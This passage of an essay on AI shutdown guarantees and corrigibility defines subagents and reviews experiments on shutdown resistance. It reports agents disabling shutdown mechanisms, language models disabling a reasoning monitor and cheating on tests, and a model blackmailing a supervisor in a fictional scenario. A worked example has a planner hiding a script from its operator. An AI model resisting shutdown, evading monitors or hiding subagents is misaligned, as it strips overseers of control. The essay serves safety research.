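Thornley objects to relying on an agent's judgement for a different reason. He thinks developers should try to train agents to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown, but that they may fail because the concept of resisting shutdown is complicated. Whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on human preferences. An agent that keeps running because it has manipulated its user is resisting shutdown, but an agent that keeps running because its user is pleased with its good work is not. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to understand a good deal about what people want. Developers might reward the wrong behaviour, the agent might learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, and nobody has a reliable way to check.

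Thornley therefore suggests a simpler condition as a further line of defence. Developers would train the agent to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length, where a life ends when the agent is shut down. The agent could prefer to achieve more in a life of a given length, but it would choose at random between lives of different lengths. He shows that, with some additional conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each length is when it decides what to do.

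Suppose the principal will either stop the planner at noon or let it run all week, and the planner can give up something small to make the noon shutdown less likely.

| | Value if stopped at noon | Value if it runs all week | Chance of a noon shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| Pay to make shutdown less likely | 9 | 99 | 10% |

An ordinary expected utility maximiser gives up one unit of value to interfere with the button, because that raises its expected value from 55 to 90. Thornley's agent compares 10 with 9 and 100 with 99, so it leaves the button alone. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents to choose this way, and report that the method works well in that setting.

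Thornley concedes that it is hard to ensure that an agent always prefers to create subagents that people can shut down. He replies that artificial agents can easily copy themselves exactly, and an exact copy of an agent that doesn't resist shutdown won't resist it either. To make a capable agent with a different disposition, the original would probably have to train it and work out how to get it to do what the original wants. People could also watch for this kind of training more easily than for every possible form of resistance. Thornley adds that an agent that won't give anything up to avoid shutdown won't give anything up to hide its subagents for that purpose either, so people should be able to notice them and intervene.

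The first point is a good one about copies, but it helps much less with the rest of the building project. The cement script isn't a copy and has no disposition to inherit. The planner can also give work to another company's language model without training anything, and that model may have quite different dispositions.

The second point depends on what the planner would be protecting. Suppose the planner expects to be shut down at noon, and a script that survives the shutdown would do work worth another 20. If the planner leaves the script where the operator can see it, the operator removes it and the total value is 10. If the planner hides the script, and hiding it reduces the total by 1, the total is 10 + 20 − 1 = 29. The planner's own life ends at noon in both cases, so it is allowed to prefer one to the other, and it prefers to hide the script. Thornley's reply seems to work when hiding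 a subagent would only prolong the planner's own life, but not when it would protect work that carries on afterwards. He could fix this by saying that the planner's life continues until all its subagents have stopped, but then he would need a definition of "subagent".

*Corrigibility Transformation* raises a different objection to Thornley's proposal. An agent that follows the proposal ignores how likely each length is, so it treats even a very small chance of continuing after a shutdown command as if it were certain. Hudson argues that the proposal therefore does not make an agent corrigible and can also make it perform worse.

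### Whether current systems look for gaps

These arguments matter most if AI systems look for ways around the rules people give them. Some of the clearest evidence that they do comes from very simple systems. In one grid-world experiment in *Corrigibility Transformation*, an agent learned by trial and error to reach a target. On the way it had to cross a tile that sent an official shutdown signal nine times in ten, unless the agent had first made a detour to push a button that disabled the tile. The grid also had a second, unofficial shutdown tile, which the agent was meant to disable.

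Hudson trained 64 agents in each of several ways. Ordinary agents could refuse the official signal and usually did, so they had little use for the button. Of these, 7 pushed it when both tiles were active, and none did when only the official tile was. Of the agents that could not refuse the signal once it arrived, 40 pushed the button when both tiles were active and 51 did when only the official tile was. Of the agents trained with Hudson's own method, which removes the benefit of avoiding the signal, 2 pushed the button in the first case and none in the second.

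A second experiment had a similar result. Agents collected fruit, and some of the unripe fruit was supervised, meaning that an agent that picked it would probably be instructed to change goals. Where fruit was plentiful, agents that could refuse the instruction picked 7.8 pieces of supervised fruit on average. Agents that had to accept it learned to avoid supervised fruit and picked only 0.3 on average.

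These agents are far simpler than a language model, and nobody had given them a definition to evade. But the results are what Soares and colleagues would predict. When Hudson blocked one way of avoiding correction but didn't remove the benefit of avoiding it, the agents often learned another way during training.

Hudson also tested three language models on 64 programming tasks that nobody could pass honestly. The prompt told the models to cheat, and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4 per cent of cases on average. When the prompt instead described their goal according to Hudson's method, the rate fell to 1.0 per cent. The models still cheated successfully on about 92 per cent of the tasks, so they had not stopped trying. Attempts to disguise their reasoning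 fell from 17.3 to 0.1 per cent.

The average combines very different rates for individual models. Under the first prompt, GLM-5-Turbo disabled the monitor every time, Kimi-K2.5 did so in 87.5 per cent of cases, and GPT-OSS-120B, which often refused, did so in 32.8 per cent. Under the second prompt, the rates were 0, 3.1 and 0 per cent respectively.

The fall is large, but the models may just have been following instructions. The first prompt was an instruction to pass the tests without getting caught by the monitor. The second was an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to do it. A model that followed any prompt it was given would produce much the same figures, whether or not it tended to look for gaps.

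Thorstad is sceptical of the wider evidence that models resist shutdown. In the best-known example, Claude 4 tried to blackmail a supervisor after researchers gave it access to fictional emails showing that he planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Thorstad looks most closely at the maths experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. Besides pointing to the effect of clearer instructions, he objects that the task involved no significant harm, that this was a single study of a single task, and that the problem lay largely with one model, Grok 4.

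Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the instructions said to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the instructions said that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. The resistance therefore looks more like confusion about which instruction mattered most than a determined attempt to survive.

Thorstad also questions the argument that almost any agent will try to preserve itself because this helps it achieve its goals. Staying on may help the planner finish the building, but if the planner also cares about its principal's wishes, staying on may not be best for its goals as a whole. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but its preference seems to change once he asks it to let go. An agent with preferences like that would have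 no reason to look for a gap in a shutdown rule.

This is a fair criticism of inferring future catastrophes from today's experiments, and it should lower confidence that agents will look for loopholes in order to survive. It is less reassuring to someone defining "subagent", because a planner could obey every shutdown command and still choose the helper that takes the least effort among those the definition allows. None of these experiments tested what a model builds when it has a definition of "subagent" and a reason to get around it.

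### How much precision a guarantee needs

The definition has to be more precise if the agent has a reason to search for exceptions. If it has none, a definition that misses 1 per cent of harmful designs will miss about 1 per cent of those the agent happens to produce. The operator can accept that risk or reduce it with logs and spending limits, as people do with other machinery. If the agent has a reason to search and can check its designs in advance, the same definition may offer almost no protection.

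A developer can therefore make the definition more precise or weaken the agent's reason to look for gaps, and the second may be more effective. In the earlier example, the unlisted helper was worth 9 and the stoppable one 8. If the principal compensates for the stop feature so that both are worth 9, the planner gains nothing by looking for the gap. This requires only that the planner be indifferent, much less than Harms asks for. But the developer would have to make this adjustment for every task in which an unstoppable helper has some advantage, and can't foresee them all. A planner that wanted its principal to stay in control would also avoid the gaps in tasks the developer didn't foresee, if anyone could train such a planner and confirm that the training had worked.

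Training may also lead a planner to the gaps in an inexact definition, even if the planner never looks for them. If a developer penalises the planner whenever an inexact test detects a harmful subagent, training will discourage only the designs the test catches. After enough rounds, the planner may habitually build harmful subagents that the test misses, much as the genetic algorithm arrived at a radio. A rough definition is therefore safer as a check on a finished system than as a training target, and it stays useful only if the developer doesn't keep retraining the system until it passes.

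## How the views decide five cases

The five views differ on which of the five cases on the building project a shutdown guarantee should cover. The adaptation view covers things that change what they do to serve a goal, the choices view covers whatever has taken over the planner's decisions, and the grants view covers whatever the planner started or empowered through a listed act. Under the effects view, the guarantee is instead that certain conditions will hold, such as no money leaving the project's account, no matter who might break them. Under the judgement view, a planner that wants its principal to stay in control decides what to cover.

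### Copies

Someone who copies an AI agent may be copying its weights, a running instance or a session. A session is one continuing piece of work, with the instructions, messages and results that the instance uses. A computer can save a session to disk so that a new instance can continue from the same point.

Developers already combine these in many ways. In Claude Code, a program that uses Anthropic's Claude models to write software, the main agent can hand side tasks to helpers that work in parallel. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* calls these helpers subagents and defines each as "an isolated Claude instance with its own context window". The context window is the text a model can consider at once. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, most subagents start with a description of their task and some background files, but a "fork" inherits the whole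 conversation so far and uses the same model and tools, so it starts as a very close copy of the main agent. By default, Claude can start new subagents until 20 are running at once, and subagents can start others, up to three layers below the main conversation. There is no limit on the total number of subagents in a session.

A single session can use more than one set of weights. When the main conversation uses the Claude model Fable, a subagent that explores the code may use Opus, another Claude model. If a subagent's model becomes unavailable, Claude Code can switch it to another, and the subagent continues its task. When Claude resumes a finished subagent, a new run starts under the old identifier, with the full history of the earlier run. Names are even less reliable than identifiers, since a new subagent can take the name of an old one. Claude Code refuses to deliver a message if the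 name no longer refers to the agent it reached before.

Stopping one instance stops "the agent" only if the agent is that instance, which principals seldom mean. If someone resumes the session a minute later, a new instance does the same work. If the agent is its weights, a command to stop it would also stop every other customer's instance of the model. A session is probably the best unit for a shutdown guarantee. Stopping the planner would then mean that no instance, including any fork that inherited its history, is continuing its work, and that nobody can resume the work without the principal's permission. The operator should lock the saved session rather than delete it, because the principal may need the record to find out what went wrong. A helper that started with a fresh history is not part of the planner's session, so the guarantee still has to cover it as a subagent.

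Whether a stopped helper can be restarted also depends on who stopped it. If the user stops a subagent in Claude Code, Claude can't restart it with a message unless the user has resumed it first. But if Claude stopped the subagent itself, a later message restarts it, and another subagent with the messaging tool can send that message. So if a planner obeys a stop command by stopping its own helpers, a surviving helper might be able to restart the others. The operator should stop each helper directly, which requires knowing how many there are.

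All five views cover the copy on the rented server while it is buying cement. It adapts to obstacles, it makes decisions the planner could have made, and its payments break the condition on the account. The planner also started it through a listed act, and a planner that wanted its principal to stay in control would have reported it. The views differ on copies that aren't running. Suppose the planner has saved its session on the rented server, and a new instance will start from it in a month. Until then, the saved session doesn't adapt, make decisions or pay for anything. The effects view covers it only if the operator is still checking a month later. The grants view can cover it at once, but only if the list includes saving a session and scheduling it to restart.

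### Scripts

The cement script is one of many kinds of program that a planner might leave behind. Three others show which features matter:

- A timer is one line of code that waits until six in the evening and then orders ten tonnes of cement.
- A monitor checks the stock every minute and orders more when it is low. If the monitor crashes or somebody ends it, the operating system starts it again.
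- An advised script sends the stock level and the supplier's latest emails to a language model every night, and places whatever order the model recommends.

Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* distinguishes programs like these from agents. It says a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) that runs in the background "doesn't spawn an agent", whereas a "routine" runs a Claude session on a schedule in the cloud. In a "workflow", a script holds the plan and runs many subagents. These categories help users choose a tool, but they don't settle what a guarantee should cover. Claude Code can run with nobody at the keyboard, so a single background command could start a new session. A background subagent can also leave a command running after its turn ends.

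On the adaptation view, a system counts as a subagent if it responds to changes in its circumstances. Suppose the supplier emails to say it has run out of cement. The timer and the monitor send their orders anyway, but the advised script passes the email to the model, which may recommend another supplier, so only the advised script counts as a subagent. Its program follows a fixed rule and its model just answers one question a night, so neither would be much of a problem alone. But the pair can get round obstacles, so a tester has to examine them together. The operator can stop the pair by ending the program or by revoking the key it uses to call the model.

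The monitor still fails the test for adaptation, though its restarts may look like resistance to shutdown. It would restart in the same way even if restarting no longer led to any cement. But the operator has to disable the service that restarts the monitor before ending its process, or it will start again.

Duration matters more on the effects view. If the guarantee rules out payments after midnight, the timer's six o'clock order doesn't break it, even if that order empties the account. The monitor breaks it the next time stocks run low. On the choices view, the timer has taken over one decision and the monitor every later decision about cement, but a list that names results covers both. Duration and responsiveness don't matter on the grants view, because the planner installed all three programs and gave them access to the account.

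The ability to act unattended is probably the most important feature for a guarantee. If a person has to approve every payment and checks what each request is for, all three programs can run for years without buying anything. Without required approval, a single line of code can spend all the project's money. A judicious planner would ask what a timer can do by itself, and whether the principal knows about it and can cancel it, without having to decide whether the timer is an agent.

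### Models that the planner prompts

A single query to a language model leaves almost nothing to stop. If the planner asks a model to compare two steel prices, the model's servers send an answer and finish within seconds. If the stop command arrives in the meantime, the planner will no longer be running when the answer comes back. The choices view might count the model as a subagent for those few seconds if the planner would have accepted its recommendation automatically, but this makes no practical difference after the shutdown.

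A language model does nothing between calls, so a standing instruction to negotiate all week needs a program that stores the instruction, calls the model whenever a supplier replies, and sends the model's emails. On the building project, the other company runs this program and the planner has supplied the email account. All five views give reasons for the guarantee to cover this arrangement if it can still accept offers after the stop command.

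The distinction between weights and sessions also helps classify this case. The planner didn't create the other company's model, but it opened the session in which the model is negotiating. Without the planner, no instance would be doing this work, so the arrangement is closer to creating an agent than to persuading an existing one.

A planner that persuades somebody else's agent to do something has recruited that agent. The recruited agent was already working for its own principal, and the planner has only changed what it does. Tomašev and colleagues make a related distinction between giving orders to a sub-agent and delegating to a peer with equal standing. The supplier's sales agent, which the planner persuaded to arrange a joint delivery, is a peer in this sense.

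Recruitment may not take much persuasion. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They argue that this zone is wide for current AI systems, because a model generally complies unless a request triggers one of its safety rules. If agent A asks B for something slightly wrong, B may pass the request to C without either of them questioning it. They want agents to notice when a harmless-looking request is ambiguous enough to check with a person.

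Developers can also limit what one agent can get another to do. In Claude Code, an agent can ask another to change course, but no message from an agent can alter a subagent's permissions or count as the user's approval. Claude Code also scans each subagent's final report for text that imitates system messages or mentions certain permission settings, since the subagent may have picked up instructions from a web page nobody reviewed. The scan marks suspicious text but doesn't remove it or determine whether it is malicious. These measures don't stop an agent from recruiting another for a task the second agent already has permission to do.

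The adaptation view covers the sales agent if "engaged" includes "persuaded". The choices view generally doesn't, because the sales agent is spending the supplier's money and the planner never had a say in that. The grants view misses it unless the planner logs its requests. The effects view covers it only if the joint delivery breaks one of the promised conditions, for instance if the lorry uses the site's crane after the deadline.

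If a guarantee promised that recruited agents would stop, and the operator had the power to enforce it, anyone could disable a competitor's agent by getting the planner to recruit it and then stopping the planner. A guarantee can instead promise that the operator will withdraw the planner's request and inform the recruited agent's own principal, who can decide whether the agent should continue. The operator should contact the principal as well as the agent, because the planner may have told the agent something that would lead it to disregard a withdrawal.

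### Hired people

AI agents already hire people. *Towards a happy future with AI employers* is a first-hand account of how an office AI called Bengt got a gym assembled. The people who run Bengt had given it a computer with full internet access, a phone and a camera. It couldn't do the physical work, so it found a worker, Vadim, online. It phoned him with instructions, watched his progress through the camera, paid him and left him a good review. It didn't tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching. Vadim had already guessed that Bengt was a bot from how it sounded on the phone. He found this funny and had no complaints.

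If somebody had stopped Bengt, the AI, when the gym was half built, Vadim would probably have carried on, because he had his instructions. But nobody would have supervised him or answered his questions, and he might not have been paid for the work he had finished.

Other people have longer jobs under an AI agent. Blooloop's *Andon Market* describes a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs, an AI start-up, opened as an experiment. The company signed a three-year lease and left the rest to an AI agent called Luna, which advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, and that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* reports that Luna hired three employees. One of them, who works part-time, described his AI supervisor as "a damn near non-entity". If Andon Labs stopped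 Luna, the staff would still have an employer who could pay them and tell them what to do. As far as the account shows, Vadim had no such fallback in his arrangement with Bengt.

No one can switch off a person, so a guarantee can instead require an end to three things that the planner provides.

- **Instructions.** The planner and its subagents will send no new ones, and somebody will tell the person that the old ones no longer apply.
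- **Payment.** The planner will commission no further work, but the principal will pay for work already done. A promise that no money at all will leave the account would make it impossible to pay wages, so that condition needs an exception.
- **Access.** The operator will revoke passwords, door codes and the right to spend money. The person will still remember what they have seen.

The surveyor doesn't know that the client is an AI system, so if an unknown operator cancels the inspection, the message might look like fraud. The planner could prevent this by giving the surveyor the name of a human contact at the start. Telling someone to stop immediately can also be wrong. Tomašev and colleagues point out that software already assigns work to people in ride-hailing and logistics. If that software shuts down, a driver carrying a passenger should finish the journey.

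The adaptation view counts every hired person as a subagent, since people adapt, although nobody can ensure that they will stop. The choices view covers less. Bengt hired Vadim because it couldn't assemble a gym itself, so it never had a choice about how to hold each bolt that it could hand over. But it could have chosen the order of the steps, and if it left that to Vadim, he took over one of its decisions. The grants view fits hired people best because it treats the contract and the access as things an operator can withdraw. On the effects view, it doesn't matter that the surveyor is a person, but the guarantee can't honestly include a condition that he could break at will.

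On the judgement view, the planner should tell the surveyor who the client is and tell the principal whom it has hired. Bengt didn't make the first disclosure. According to the account of its hiring, Anthropic's new constitution for Claude doesn't address how a model should behave as an employer, so a planner that relied on those written rules would have little guidance.

Some people might work for an agent without a contract. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong asks whether a "seduced human" is a subagent, and whether an idea spreading through the population could turn everyone into one. If the planner convinces a neighbour that the building must go up no matter what, the operator can't stop the neighbour by ending a payment or revoking a password. The guarantee can ensure only that the planner stops talking to the neighbour.

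### Search inside the agent

A chess program considers its possible moves, the replies to each and the replies to those. It scores the positions it reaches and picks the move with the best result it can secure. This "tree search" runs until the program has to move, and by then it has affected nothing except the choice of move. If the operator halts the program halfway, the search ends too. The planner's search for schedules is similar in this respect, although it varies whole schedules instead of looking ahead move by move.

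A large search often divides its work among many processes, so halting the planner may not stop all of it. A process on another machine that doesn't detect the halt would keep scoring schedules that nobody will use, which wastes computing time but does little other harm. A guarantee of an idle server would cover this process, as would a list that includes launching processes.

In an evolutionary search over programs, the candidates can do things themselves. *CliffSearch* (2026) describes a system that varies and selects programs for scientific tasks. In one task, the researchers fixed the neural network, the data and the tests, and let the system change only the rule that adjusts the network's weights during training. They report four runs that used only Claude models. In the two runs that used one set of prompts, no new rule that passed review beat Adam, the standard rule the search started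 with. The researchers put the best candidates online. Anyone using one of those rules can keep running it after the search has stopped.

### Learned search

A network can also learn to search without anyone programming it to. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimisation" for this in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They count a trained system as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They worried that this objective might differ from the one used in training. Anyone applying a shutdown guarantee would find such a search harder to locate than a chess program's, because no line of code starts it.

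The clearest evidence in recent interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, comes from a network that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined it in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Earlier work found that this kind of network solves more puzzles if it has extra time to process the first position, which suggests that it uses the time to plan.

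Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of the network's 96 internal channels store planned moves. If a channel for "right" is strongly active at some square, a box that reaches the square will go right. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, so another route can replace them. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

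To test whether the network relies on these path channels, the researchers erased the information the channels had stored from earlier steps. The rate of solved puzzles fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they did this to the other 37 channels instead, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random. Altering the channels for box and player movements changed the network's next action in 88.1 per cent of attempts. The main findings held in four other networks the researchers had trained separately.

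This looks much like search. It is less clear that the network meets Hubinger's definition, which requires an internal objective for scoring plans. The strength of a path's activation may play that role, but the results don't establish that the network compares complete plans by how good they are. They also give no reason to think that it has any goal other than solving puzzles.

The evidence from language models is of planning over much shorter distances. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling something a plan. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word later and to choose earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" over "a" before it reaches "accountant".

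Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on tasks like this. Only the largest, with 14 billion adjustable weights, chose "an" reliably. When the researchers switched off the features that represented the planned word, that model's performance on these examples got worse. When they amplified such features where the models had failed, performance improved greatly. Amplifying random features didn't help. In rhyming couplets, the models often represented a rhyming word early, but even the larger ones didn't prepare the rest of the line for it. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the word "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it" and built the line around it.

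In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights, for rhyme plans at the line break, before the model starts the second line. Probes could extract information about the coming rhyme from the larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the internal state at the line break with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme in 63 per cent of attempts at the most effective layer, though this figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts (the 95 per cent interval runs from 48 to 78 per cent). The largest models from the other two families hardly changed, because they kept relying on the last word of the first line. An overseer who finds a goal with a probe therefore shouldn't assume that the system is using it.

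Planning a rhyme is very different from pursuing a hidden aim, and these models are smaller than the strongest current systems, so the experiments neither show nor rule out mesa-optimisation in a capable planner. That uncertainty may matter less for a shutdown guarantee than it first appears, because a learned search uses the network's temporary activations. Those disappear when the operator halts the host instance, which ends the search whether or not anyone can find it. But the weights retain what the network learned, so the same search can start again in any copy or resumed session. A search with its own aim could also have influenced what the planner set up before the stop command.

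If a search produces a program and the planner runs it on another machine, halting the planner doesn't stop the program. The operator then has to treat it like any other script or agent that the planner left behind. Under the adaptation view, the answer depends on whether the program itself adapts, however sophisticated the search that found it was. The grants view applies when the planner launches the program or gives it access to something. The judgement view is harder to apply, because the planner may not understand what its search has found. Bird and Layzell's genetic algorithm produced a circuit that worked as a radio, and a planner running that search could easily have told its principal that the circuit was an ordinary oscillator. A cautious planner would ask before running such a program where the principal couldn't stop it.

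The table shows whether each view would have a guarantee cover these things, and what a planner with good judgement would do about them.

| Case | Adaptation | Choices | Effects | Grants | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Yes | Yes | If it pays for something or its server must be idle | Yes | Report it and keep it stoppable |
| Saved session | Once it runs | Once it runs | Once it breaks a condition | If the list includes saving and scheduling | Report where it is |
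| Timer with access to money | No | If the list names results | If it pays after the deadline | Yes | Make it easy to cancel |
| Monitor that restarts | No | If the list names results | If it pays after the deadline | Yes | Explain how to disable it |
| Script that calls a model | Yes | Yes | If it pays after the deadline | Yes | Report both parts |
| Single query | No, because it has finished | Only while it runs | No | Nothing left to withdraw | Nothing to do |
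| Model with a standing instruction | Yes, unless a test shows otherwise | Yes | If it accepts offers after the deadline | Yes | Agree in advance how to stop it |
| Recruited agent | If "engaged" includes "persuaded" | Usually not | If it breaks a condition | If the list includes requests | Tell both principals |
| Hired person | Yes, but nobody can ensure that they stop | Only for choices the planner could have made | If they break a condition | Yes, for instructions, pay and access | Disclose the AI and name a human contact |
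| Search inside the planner | No, because it stops with the planner | Yes, but it stops with the planner | No | No | Nothing to do |
| Program that a search produced, running elsewhere | If the program adapts | If it decides something for the planner | If it breaks a condition | Yes | Ask before running it |
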